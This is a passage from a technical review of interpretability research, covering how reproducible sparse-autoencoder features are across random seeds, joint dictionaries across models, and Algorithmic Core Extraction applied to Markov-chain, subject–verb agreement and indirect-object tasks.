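Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimate a separate reappearance probability for each feature. They choose one SAE as the anchor and train N others from different seeds. For each anchor feature i, they compute

p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a decoder direction whose cosine with feature i is at least θ) / N.

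They call a feature stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. Several anchor features can match the same feature in another SAE, but requiring one-to-one matches selected nearly the same features.

In the main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, with 16,384 features each and k = 64. Every SAE was trained on the same billion tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. A feature counts as stable if it appears in at least 91 of the other 95 SAEs, and unstable if it appears in at most 4.

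About 52% of the features were stable, 10% were unstable, and the other 38% were in between. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, so we would expect a second SAE to have about 75% of the features. This is the figure to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 42% and 30%. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes.

The exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern. Gerasimov and colleagues warn that they depend on both cut-offs. In their comparison across models, they also report different figures for the same GPT-2 layer and dictionary size, 8% unstable and 45% stable, and don't explain the difference. The unstable share in that comparison ranged from 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma-2 2B to 47% for a large dictionary on Pythia-160m.

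### What the unstable features do

Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Automatic explanations of unstable features more often described spelling, such as words that start with "Tro", while those of stable features more often described grammar or meaning, such as reflexive pronouns. Among features with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% for stable ones. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88% accuracy, though the test set had only 100 examples.

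Gerasimov and colleagues also tested how much each group contributes to the SAE's output. They set N randomly chosen stable features to zero and measured the drop in explained variance, then did the same with 4N unstable features to make up for their lower activity. In a second test, they put the resulting reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured its next-token loss. In both tests, removing the unstable features did much less harm than removing the stable ones.

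The factor of four is enough to correct for firing frequency, since 4 × 0.18% is more than 0.44%. It may not correct for strength, because stable features more often reach high values when they fire. The test could therefore partly reflect weak features mattering less, whether or not they recur. The test also covers only random subsets. With about 1,600 unstable features available, N can't exceed about 400 of the roughly 8,600 stable ones.

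### Longer training and other kinds of SAE

More training removes only some of the instability. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off near 8%. Training on 10 billion tokens, ten times as many as in the main experiment, lowered the share by only about two percentage points.

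The type of SAE has a larger effect. The next table compares several types on GPT-2 at layer 7, all with 16,384 features. BatchTopK limits the average number of active features per token to k across a batch, HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
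|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
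| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty have almost no unstable features, which agrees with Paulo and Belrose. But they need 91 active features per token to reconstruct the activations about as well as a TopK SAE does with 32. JumpReLU offers a better compromise. With 93 active features, it matches the explained variance of TopK with 80, and only 3.8% of its features are unstable, compared with 11.8% for TopK.

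### A control with an untrained network

An untrained network is a useful control here too, because common words might produce the same SAE features in any network. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Across a wide range of thresholds, a much smaller share of features was stable than in the trained GPT-2, and most were unstable. The recurrence in the main experiment therefore depends on structure that GPT-2 acquired in training.

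Many features from the random network nevertheless received accurate automatic explanations. A feature can fire on an easily described set of tokens without reflecting anything the network has learned, so a convincing explanation can't replace a test across seeds.

### Shared subspaces without shared directions

If an unstable feature is missing from another SAE, the other SAE may still cover the same part of activation space with different directions. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of each group of decoder directions. If σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of the matrix of directions, and pₖ is σₖ divided by their sum, then

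effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

The effective rank equals m when m singular values are equal and the rest are zero. With equal numbers of directions from each group, the effective rank was about 450 to 500 for unstable features and about 620 for stable ones, out of 768 dimensions.

They then found that the r main directions of one SAE's unstable features captured nearly as much of another SAE's unstable features as they did of the first SAE's. A linear classifier that identified one SAE's unstable features from their decoder directions worked almost as well on other SAEs. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, levelled off at around 0.7. Labelling every feature as unstable would give about 0.18 if a tenth of them are.

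Unstable features therefore tend to occupy a similar region in every SAE, but the region is large. In 768 dimensions, a random 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59% of a random direction's squared length, so we can infer little from these results about where any individual feature lies.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a small synthetic data set to check that such a shared region could make features unstable. It has 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of them point in generic directions and the other 20 lie in one plane. Each activation is the sum of eight randomly drawn features.

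The SAEs recovered the generic features almost perfectly in nearly every seed. The plane features reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, and the learned directions matched the true ones poorly. But the subspace the SAEs learned for the plane was much more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

Three features in the plane, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), show why the individual directions are ambiguous. If the first two are active, their sum is (1, 1), which is also 1.41 times the third. The SAE receives only the sum, which doesn't determine whether two features were active or one strong one. Any two directions on either side of (1, 1) can also reconstruct it. Generic features don't have this problem. In 32 dimensions, any 16 of them are linearly independent, so two different combinations of eight can't give the same activation.

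The ambiguity within the plane can't fully explain the low reappearance probability. At the paper's usual threshold of 0.7, two directions match if they are within 45.6 degrees of each other, so four evenly spaced directions would be enough to match every direction in the plane. At least one of 20 random directions in the plane would match a given direction 99.7% of the time. The SAEs must have learned few directions in the plane, or directions that tilt out of it. The ambiguity reduces matches more in larger subspaces. In ten dimensions, at least one of 20 random directions would match a given direction only about 15% of the time.

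Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the true plane features. They took activations where only one unstable feature was active, added the reconstruction error to that feature's direction, and clustered the results. This required knowing how many features to look for, and retraining the encoder with the recovered directions didn't improve the explained variance. They regard the synthetic model as evidence for one possible mechanism and don't claim it explains every unstable feature in a real network.

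### Does an SAE need to be consistent?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat consistency across SAE seeds as an essential test and report it routinely. If features change with the seed, other groups can't replicate findings about them, and researchers have to interpret each new dictionary from scratch. *Position* measures consistency by finding the best one-to-one matching between the features of two dictionaries and averaging the absolute cosine similarity of the matched pairs.

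Their theoretical argument relies on a uniqueness theorem. The theorem applies to dictionaries in which no two different combinations of at most k features give the same vector, which they call the spark condition. If two such dictionaries perfectly reconstruct a rich enough data set, using at most k features for each example, the dictionaries must be the same except for the order and scale of their features.

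Real SAEs don't meet these conditions. The ones in the table above explain only 83% to 90% of the variance. The theorem guarantees uniqueness for a data set of k × C(F, k)² suitable examples, where C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from F. For 16,384 features and k = 20, that is about 10¹³³ examples. Fewer might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The plane in the synthetic model also violates the spark condition, because (1, 0) + (0, 1) equals 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71).

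Song and colleagues' experiments give better support for their position. TopK SAEs trained with different seeds reached an average cosine of 0.82 on a residual layer of Pythia-160m and 0.79 on Gemma-2 2B. Features that fired more often were more consistent. On Pythia, the average cosine rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. Even in this case, about one feature in six had a partner with a cosine below 0.58.

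Song and colleagues also found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were much less consistent than TopK SAEs, with an average cosine of 0.47 on Pythia. The other two studies found the opposite ranking. Many features in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs rarely or never fired, which lowers the average because training hardly changes those features' directions. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra loss term to revive inactive features, which may explain much of the difference. Song and colleagues also attribute the 30% overlap on Llama to standard SAEs, but Paulo and Belrose obtained it with TopK, the type Song and colleagues favour.

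Paulo and Belrose instead take instability as a reason to regard SAE features as one useful way to divide up activation space, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. They note that some hopes for AI safety, such as checking that a model will never lie, depend on having a complete list. Song and colleagues reply that even a merely useful decomposition helps science more if its parts are stable.

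Consistency also differs from correctness. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on synthetic data with only 80 true ones. The SAEs recovered the true features well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but agreed less well with each other, at 0.77. They had learned several good versions of each feature, and the best match between runs could involve any of them. Song and colleagues also warn that if k is too small, SAEs may agree with each other but all miss some of the true features.

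Even perfect agreement across seeds wouldn't establish a unique list of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs of different sizes. Larger SAEs contained some features similar to those in smaller ones and others that the smaller SAEs lacked. A second SAE trained on the decoder directions could break those directions into more specific parts. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective, and they are unsure whether a canonical set of features exists.

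Gerasimov and colleagues cite another reason for doubt from Bhalla and colleagues, who argued in 2026 that a concept with several dimensions can have many valid SAE bases. For example, if a network represents the time of day as a circle, two valid SAEs might cover it differently, one with features centred on 3, 9, 15 and 21 o'clock and the other with features centred on midnight, 6, 12 and 18 o'clock.

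These arguments weaken claims about individual features more than claims about the representation as a whole. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports an example from neural networks that solve physics equations. SAEs trained on the same network from different seeds had an average matched cosine of only about 0.35, but the measured localisation of the features' causal effects was stable across network seeds.

### Making dictionaries more stable

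One way to reduce instability is to restrict the dictionary. Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025 and tested on vision models, tie each direction to archetypes derived from the training data. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text activations, they couldn't get competitive reconstruction.

Another approach is to change the loss. Squared error gives little weight to low-variance directions, where unstable features may lie. Gerasimov and colleagues replaced it with rᵀ(Σ + λI)^(−α) r, where r is the reconstruction error, Σ is the covariance of the activations and λ is a small constant. Setting α to 0 gives squared error, and larger values give more weight to low-variance directions. Increasing α could reduce the share of unstable features, but it substantially lowered the explained variance.

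Pooling features from several SAEs worked better. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the decoder directions from SAEs trained with different seeds, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 features that recurred most often. After being tuned on about two million tokens, the new SAE had an explained variance close to that of an ordinary SAE. An SAE built from the features that recurred least often did worse than one trained from random weights on the same number of tokens.

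The pooled SAE scored slightly higher than a standard one on automatic interpretation (0.850 against 0.818) and on using one feature to detect a concept (0.673 against 0.656). It scored lower on two tests of targeted interventions, and the larger drop was from 0.107 to 0.090.

Pooling requires training several SAEs to produce one. It could also discard useful features, because the features that recur least tend to be rare ones. Tuning made some of the selected features less stable again, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues note that their result doesn't show that a single training run could be equally stable without a tradeoff.

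High recurrence is partly guaranteed here because the features were selected for recurring. A stricter test would be to build two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of SAEs and check how many features the dictionaries share.

### Comparing SAEs across model seeds

When the model seed changes too, we have to align the runs before we match decoder directions. For the residual stream, we can use a fitted rotation to map one SAE's directions into the other run's coordinates.

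We also need the same-model baseline described in the first section. Suppose two SAEs on one model share 75% of their features, while SAEs on two aligned models share 60%. Changing the SAE seed alone leaves 25% of features unmatched, so differences between the models explain only part of the 40% mismatch. If the two sources of mismatch are independent, about 0.60/0.75, or 80%, of the features carry over between the models.

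Errors in the alignment can make the models look more different than they are. Suppose two SAEs on the same model learn versions of a feature whose cosine similarity is 0.8, and the fitted rotation between models is off by 30 degrees for that feature. If the two errors point in unrelated directions, the cosine after alignment is 0.8 × cos 30°, or about 0.69. The feature then falls just below the threshold even though both models have it.

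We can use the two half-data rotations from the previous section's controls to estimate part of this error for each feature. If we map a dictionary to the second model with one rotation and back with the inverse of the other, every feature should return to its original direction. Any that don't are too poorly aligned to compare fairly. This check detects errors from limited data, but not cases where no rotation fits.

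Shared starting weights may explain McCann's high decoder cosines, and they could have affected other work. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection used the same random seed. They suspect this is why another group found good matches between SAEs on neighbouring layers.

### Training one dictionary on several models

Instead of matching separate dictionaries afterwards, we can train one dictionary on several models at once. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024 as a variant of the SAE that can do this. For two models A and B, *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) gives its features as

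f(x) = ReLU(W_A a_A(x) + W_B a_B(x) + b),

where a_A(x) and a_B(x) are the two models' activations for the same input. Two separate decoders then reconstruct each model's activations from f(x).

A crosscoder gives each feature a separate direction in each model, so it doesn't need a fitted rotation. In the toy example from the first section, network A has the hidden vector (x₁, x₂) and network B has (−x₂, x₁), where x₁ represents plurality. A crosscoder feature with encoder weights (0.5, 0) for A and (0, 0.5) for B computes ReLU(x₁), which is 1 for plural subjects and 0 otherwise. Its decoder directions are (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B.

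Joint training can also make features look more alike than they are. The crosscoder computes one activation per feature from both models, so each feature necessarily fires identically in both. If model A represents plural subjects and model B represents only the word "are", the crosscoder may combine them into one feature because the two often occur together.

*SPARC* (2025) uses a stricter objective. It encodes each model's activations separately but requires the same features to be active in all of them. Its loss is

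Σ error(xˢ, D_s(zˢ)) + λ Σ error(xᵗ, D_t(zˢ)),

where zˢ is the code computed from model s, D_t is the decoder for model t, and the second sum runs over all pairs of different models. The second term penalises codes from one model that fail to reconstruct another model's activations. A low value on new data shows that model s alone carries enough information to reconstruct model t, which a crosscoder's reconstruction error doesn't show. As with stitching, this is still weaker than showing that the two models use the same features.

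Other joint methods also have to deal with the models' different coordinates. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trains one SAE that accepts activations from any of several pretrained networks. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) first maps each model's activations to a common number of dimensions with a fixed random projection. The projection roughly preserves distances within each model but doesn't align the models, so the shared encoder has to learn the alignment.

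*Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) shows a drawback of sharing one dictionary between image and text embeddings. In synthetic tests where the same concept had different directions in the two sets of embeddings, a shared SAE distorted those directions more than separate SAEs did. Reordering the separate SAEs' features afterwards was enough to match the concepts. Two model seeds are probably a harder case, since their raw directions may be almost unrelated. A shared dictionary for them would therefore need either separate encoders and decoders or a rotation fitted beforehand.

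Joint dictionaries need the same controls as separate ones. We can train a joint dictionary on shuffled pairs of activations to see how many features appear shared by chance. We should also train several from different SAE seeds on the same pair of models, because different joint dictionaries can also fit the same activations almost equally well.

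## Extracting the computation that runs share

Matching features between runs requires a fitted map or a joint dictionary, and either can introduce errors. One can instead analyse each run separately and compare only quantities that stay the same under any change of coordinates, but it is hard to find one that reflects what the network computes and not just the task or the inputs.

### Eigenvalues and other invariants

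Suppose a run's state at each step is a fixed matrix times its previous state, z_{t+1} = Az_t, and A has rows (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.5). The first coordinate shrinks by 10% at every step and the second by half. We change coordinates with the shear S, which sends (a, b) to (a + b, b). The new state z′ = Sz follows z′_{t+1} = SAS⁻¹z′_t, and SAS⁻¹ has rows (0.9, −0.4) and (0, 0.5). The second coordinate now seems to feed into the first, but both matrices describe the same process.

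The two matrices have the same eigenvalues. An eigenvector v of A is a direction that A only rescales, so Av = λv for some eigenvalue λ. Then

SAS⁻¹(Sv) = SAv = λSv,

so Sv is an eigenvector of the new matrix with the same λ. The eigenvalues here are 0.9 and 0.5 in both coordinate systems, while the eigenvector for 0.5 moves from (0, 1) to (1, 1).

This argument applies only if A maps a space to itself. If A maps one space to another, the coordinates of the two spaces can change independently. A then becomes SAT⁻¹, where T changes the input coordinates and S changes the output coordinates, and this matrix can have completely different eigenvalues. Only the rank of A, the number of independent directions in its output, stays the same under every such change.

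| Quantity | Changes of coordinates that preserve it |
|---|---|
| Rank of a linear map | Any invertible map at each end |
| Dimension of a subspace | Any invertible map |
| Eigenvalues of a map from a space to itself | Any invertible map |
| Singular values of a linear map | Rotations and reflections |
| Attention patterns | All the free changes in Section 2, after pairing up the heads |
| Effect on the output of removing a head or neuron | The same, after pairing up the heads or neurons |
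| Effect on the output of removing a subspace by orthogonal projection | Rotations and reflections |

The last row is narrower because a stretch changes which directions are perpendicular to a subspace, and so changes what remains after we remove that subspace. The shear also changes the singular values of A from 0.9 and 0.5 to about 1.01 and 0.45.

Some researchers compare whole matrices up to a rotation instead of comparing only eigenvalues. Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) fits a linear map to each network's step-by-step activity. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) gives the distance between two such maps as

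d(A_X, A_Y) = min ‖A_X − CA_YC⁻¹‖,

where C ranges over rotations and reflections. For our two matrices the distance is 0.31, even though their eigenvalues agree, because no rotation can undo a shear. That is the appropriate standard for a residual stream, where only rotations are free.

DSA can detect differences that similarity scores miss. In *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024), fully pretrained recurrent networks had a DSA dissimilarity of 0.341 to partially pretrained ones and 0.600 to untrained ones, while CKA and Procrustes failed to separate the training schedules. But *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) points out that DSA assumes a linear system describes the network well.

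### How Algorithmic Core Extraction works

Most of a layer's dimensions have little to do with any one task, so we have to find the relevant subspace before we can study its dynamics. Schiffman introduced Algorithmic Core Extraction (ACE) to find this subspace.

The idea comes from the theory of linear systems. Part of a system's hidden state may be unaffected by the inputs, and part may have no effect on the output. If we discard both parts, we are left with the system's core, which is the smallest system with the same behaviour and is unique up to a change of coordinates. Two linear systems that behave identically therefore always have the same core, so we learn nothing new by finding that they share one. No such theorem covers transformers, so we have to test experimentally whether two runs share a core.

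ACE has six steps:

1. **Record activations.** Run N inputs through the network, subtract the mean activation at the chosen layer, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix H.
2. **Compute Jacobians.** Choose a function f from the layer's activation to the outputs that matter for the task, such as the logits (the raw scores for each possible next token). For each input, compute how much each output changes with each coordinate of the activation. Stack these derivatives in a matrix J.
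3. **Decompose the product.** Compute the singular value decomposition HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ. A large singular value marks a direction that varies across inputs and also affects the output.
4. **Project back.** Keep the first r columns of U, written U_r. The core is the subspace spanned by the columns of HᵀU_r. If Q is an orthonormal basis for it, P = QQᵀ projects activations onto it.
5. **Test the core.** Replace each activation h with Ph. If performance survives, the core is sufficient. Then replace h with h − Ph. If performance falls to about chance, the core is necessary.
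6. **Fit an operator.** Write the activation in core coordinates as z = Qᵀh and fit a matrix A by least squares so that z_{t+1} ≈ Az_t. Its eigenvalues can then be compared across runs.

Suppose a layer has three independent directions. The activations vary widely along the first, but the output does not depend on it. They vary a little along the second, and the output changes with it. The output is extremely sensitive to the third, but the activations never vary along it. Principal component analysis (PCA) would select the first direction, and a ranking by sensitivity would select the third. ACE selects the second, the only one that carries information from the input to the output.

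Steps 1 to 4 also work in any linear coordinate frame. If we multiply the activations by an invertible matrix S, H becomes HSᵀ and J becomes JS⁻¹. The product HJᵀ stays the same, and the new core is the old one transformed by S. PCA lacks this property. The tests in step 5 depend on right angles, so in general only a rotation leaves their results unchanged.

For two classes, ACE can reduce to taking the difference between the class means, which researchers already use as a steering vector. If y holds the class labels and the output is a least-squares readout, the readout weights are w = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀy. The core is then the direction HᵀHw = Hᵀy, which is proportional to this difference.

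### The Markov-chain experiment

The clearest test of ACE across seeds is the Markov-chain experiment from the first section. The chain has four states in a ring. At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.75 and moves to the next state with probability 0.25. Its transition matrix T has eigenvalues 1, 0.75 + 0.25i, 0.75 − 0.25i and 0.5. Every Markov chain has the eigenvalue 1, so Schiffman left it out of the comparison.

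Schiffman trained the three one-layer transformers on 3,000 sequences of 32 tokens. Their three-dimensional cores were nearly orthogonal in raw coordinates. Between any two runs, the first two canonical correlations were 0.999 and the third was 0.93 to 0.96, with a mean of about 0.98. The operator fitted in each core had two eigenvalues of about 0.75 ± 0.25i and a third between 0.48 and 0.51.

Schiffman suggests that cores that recover a task's structure in this way may be internal models of the process that generated the data. But there is a simpler explanation for the eigenvalues.

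### How the data can supply the eigenvalues

Take a chain with only two symbols, which repeats its current symbol with probability 0.9. We encode the symbols as any two different numbers, a and b. After a, the next number is 0.9a + 0.1b on average, and after b it is 0.1a + 0.9b. The slope of the line that predicts the next number from the current one is therefore

(0.8a − 0.8b)/(a − b) = 0.8.

This is the chain's second eigenvalue. We get it without training a network, and it is the same whether we encode the symbols as 0 and 1 or as 7 and −2.

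The same reasoning works for the four-state chain. We can write each token as a list with a 1 in its own position and 0 in the other three, subtract the average list, and call the result u_t. The four possible values of u_t span three dimensions, because the entries of each one sum to zero. Given the current token, the average of u_{t+1} is Tᵀu_t. With enough data, least squares recovers Tᵀ on this three-dimensional space, where its eigenvalues are 0.75 ± 0.25i and 0.5.

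Suppose a network's core encodes the current token as z_t = Bu_t, where B is any invertible matrix. The fitted operator is then BTᵀB⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues as Tᵀ. If a second network uses B′ instead, the invertible matrix B′B⁻¹ maps the first core's states exactly onto the second's, so all three canonical correlations are 1. Unrelated coordinate frames are enough to explain the low overlap, as the first section showed.

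Any one-to-one linear encoding of the current token, even one made of four random vectors, would therefore reproduce the core's size, the low overlap, the high canonical correlations and the matching eigenvalues.

The architecture makes this explanation more plausible. In a one-layer transformer, a position can attend to the layer's inputs at earlier positions, but not to its outputs there. The network therefore never computes z_{t+1} from z_t, and the fitted operator describes how the tokens follow one another. Studies of neural recordings face a related problem. Simulations in *BRAID* (2025), a method for modelling brain activity, show that ignoring a system's input can distort the estimated eigenvalues of its own dynamics.

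The accuracy scores don't show whether a network has learned the transition probabilities either. The most likely next token is always the current one, so a network that repeats its input reaches the best possible accuracy of 0.75. To find out whether a network has learned the other transition probability, 0.25, we would have to look at the probabilities it assigns to the next token, which form a four-by-four matrix that we could compare with T. That would test the network's behaviour, and we wouldn't need to find a core to do it.

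Shared inputs can also make static representations look alike. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), two ResNets with random weights had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a pretrained ResNet and a fine-tuned one. Adjusting for similarities among the inputs lowered the random pair's score to 0.43.

### Controls for the Markov experiment

Schiffman also trained 12 networks on the same chain and compared their cores with two controls. The average canonical correlations were 0.89, 0.65 and 0.16 for random three-dimensional subspaces of the trained networks, and 0.90, 0.79 and 0.45 for ACE applied to untrained networks. The first two correlations are high even without a learned core, so the mean of all three is a poor summary. The third correlation was 0.95 for the trained cores, well above both controls.

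Neither control recovered the chain's eigenvalues. This is consistent with the derivation above because an untrained transformer doesn't encode the current token cleanly. Its hidden state also contains the token's position and traces of earlier tokens, and ACE chooses directions according to random output weights. The extra content acts like noise. In the two-symbol example, adding independent noise with the same variance as the signal would halve the slope from 0.8 to 0.4.

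The untrained control therefore shows that training produces a cleaner encoding of the current token in the core. It doesn't show that the core contains the transition probabilities, because a network trained only to repeat its input would need the same clean encoding. More generally, beating an untrained baseline shows that learning matters but doesn't identify what the networks learned. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) also illustrates the limits of such controls. Untrained vision networks shared dimensions with one another far above chance, but those dimensions differed strongly from the ones that trained networks learn.

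Two other controls would be more decisive. We could train a network to copy its current token and run the whole analysis on that network. We could also feed Schiffman's trained networks independent random tokens instead of sequences from the chain. If the fitted eigenvalues then fall to about zero, the original ones came from the data.

### What the ablations add

Unlike correlations and eigenvalues, the ablation tests intervene on the network, so they provide evidence about which directions it uses. Removing the first three ACE directions reduced accuracy to between 0.24 and 0.27 in all 12 networks, where chance is 0.25. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace left accuracy at 0.75. Schiffman also used CCA on the full hidden states to find the three directions that correlated best across seeds, and these were neither necessary nor sufficient. A strong correlation between runs therefore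 doesn't guarantee that either network uses those directions.

Part of this result may follow from the method, though. Suppose the logits depend linearly on the hidden state, as they do after a transformer's last normalisation step, and write them as Wh. With four possible tokens, there are only four logits, so the core can't have more than four dimensions. If ACE keeps every direction with a nonzero singular value, the core is the span of ΣWᵀ, where Σ is now the covariance of the activations. Removing the core leaves the logits W(I − P)h, and their covariance with the original logits is

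W(I − P)ΣWᵀ = 0,

because P leaves every vector in the core unchanged. On the data used to find the core, the remaining logits are uncorrelated with the original ones no matter what the network has learned. A sharp fall in accuracy is then hardly surprising.

This guarantee no longer holds if the network applies nonlinear operations after the chosen layer, or if we keep fewer directions. Ablations are more informative in those cases, especially on inputs that weren't used to find the core. In the Markov networks, they show that the output depends on the core, but not that the core predicts the chain in any particular way. The next section applies the same method to modular addition, where it gives a richer result.

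### One axis for subject–verb agreement

Schiffman next applied ACE to six pretrained language models. These models differ in more than their random seed, so agreement between them would suggest that a core can also survive changes in architecture and training data.

The task was to choose a singular or plural verb after prompts such as "The key to the cabinets". Schiffman wrote 1,200 prompts, half with a singular subject, and used half of the prompts to find the core. The output function f was the summed logits for "are" and "were" minus the summed logits for "is" and "was". For each model, Schiffman chose the layer where flipping the core (reflecting the activation through the mean along the core) had the largest effect. This layer was always in about the last eighth of the network.

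The core was a single axis in every model. The table reports performance as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen plural prompt gets a higher plural score than a randomly chosen singular one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 is a complete reversal.

| Model | Layer | Unchanged | Core only | Core removed | Core flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 12 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
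| GPT-2 Medium | 22 of 24 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 28 of 32 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 42 of 42 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62 of 64 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Removing the axis lowered performance to well below chance. Each prompt pairs the subject with another noun of the opposite number, so a score below 0.5 means the models tended to pick the verb that agrees with the wrong noun. Other directions may still encode the wrong noun's number and determine the answer once the main axis is gone.

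Flipping the axis can reverse which verb form a model favors. After "The key next to the cabinets", the flip reduced the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. When Schiffman adjusted the strength of the flip for each token during longer generations, the models also made errors with verbs that f doesn't include. One wrote that artificial intelligence "have already made great strides".

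### Is a shared axis a shared mechanism?

Finding an axis for a two-way distinction is unsurprising in itself. Any model that reliably chooses between singular and plural verbs must have different average activations for the two kinds of prompt somewhere before its output. The difference between two averages is always a single direction. The direction ACE found was close to the difference between these averages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.92.

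The meaning of a one-dimensional result also depends on the layer. In GPT-2 Large, Schiffman took the axis from the final normalised state, where f is a linear function. ACE can only find one dimension there, so finding one is not evidence of how the model represents number. At the layer before, where the remaining computation is nonlinear, the second direction had only about 1/2,500 of the first's energy (squared singular value). In the other five models it had between 1/531 and 1/40. Those ratios are better evidence that one direction dominates.

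Schiffman compared models by projecting the activation for each prompt onto each model's axis and correlating the results. The correlations were 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 across families. Some correlation is inevitable because every axis separates the same singular prompts from the same plural ones. If each coordinate were the subject's grammatical number, coded as +1 or −1, plus independent Gaussian noise, the core-only scores in the table would imply baseline correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 within the GPT-2 family and 0.5 to 0.7 across families.

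The observed correlations were mostly higher than this, and they stayed positive after Schiffman removed the effects of both nouns' numbers. The models therefore agree on more than the right answer. For instance, the same sentence structures may be difficult for different models. But such agreement could arise from the prompts even if the models determine the subject's number in different ways.

The axis shows where each model holds its decision shortly before choosing a verb. To share a mechanism, the models would also have to identify the subject, ignore the other noun and carry the subject's number to the position just before the verb in the same way. Two models could use different attention heads for these steps and still end up with equivalent axes.

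### Connected cores for indirect objects

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a harder test because the model has to combine information from several places. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". The model has to detect that "John" appears twice and predict the other name.

Schiffman first looked for a core at the final token alone. In each of the same six models, a core of 7 to 21 dimensions was enough to give the right name, and flipping it reversed the answer. But removing it did little harm, with AUC still between 0.80 and 1.00, which suggests that the information also reaches the output by other routes.

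Schiffman therefore extracted a second core at the repeated name, in an earlier layer. The smallest pair of cores that passed every test had 16 to 143 dimensions in total, or 1.6% to 4.8% of the model's width. On new sentences and names, keeping only these cores preserved performance (AUC above 0.99), and flipping either one reversed the answer. Removing both reduced AUC to between 0.53 and 0.69.

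The new sentences matter because Schiffman chose the size of each core so that removing it would lower AUC to 0.55 on the original sentences. For the three GPT-2 models, Schiffman also compared ACE cores with PCA subspaces of the same size on a separate set of prompts. Removing the ACE cores reduced AUC to between 0.52 and 0.55, while removing the PCA subspaces left it between 0.70 and 0.92.

Schiffman then fitted a matrix A that predicts the core state at the final token from the core state at the repeated name. Unlike the Markov operator, A follows a path that information can take through the network, because the final position can attend to the earlier one. To test A with an intervention, Schiffman replaced the core state at the repeated name with the state from a matching sentence in which the other name repeats. A was fitted without any such swaps, but it predicted 61% to 87% of the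 resulting change at the final token. A matrix fitted on shuffled pairs predicted about 0%.

The two cores have different coordinates, so A has no meaningful eigenvalues to compare across models. Schiffman instead fitted linear maps between the corresponding cores of two models and used them to transfer A from one model to the other. Over all 30 ordered pairs of models, the transferred operator explained an average of 60% of the change after a swap, compared with 77% for each model's own operator and about 0% when the maps came from shuffled prompts. Transfer was best into GPT-2 Small, at 89%, but that model's final core has only two dimensions. Transfer into each of the other five models averaged between 50% and 63%.

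The carried operator removed 49% of the error left by the best single fixed direction, so it must capture more than a two-way distinction. It must predict something about how the change differs between prompts, such as which names are involved.

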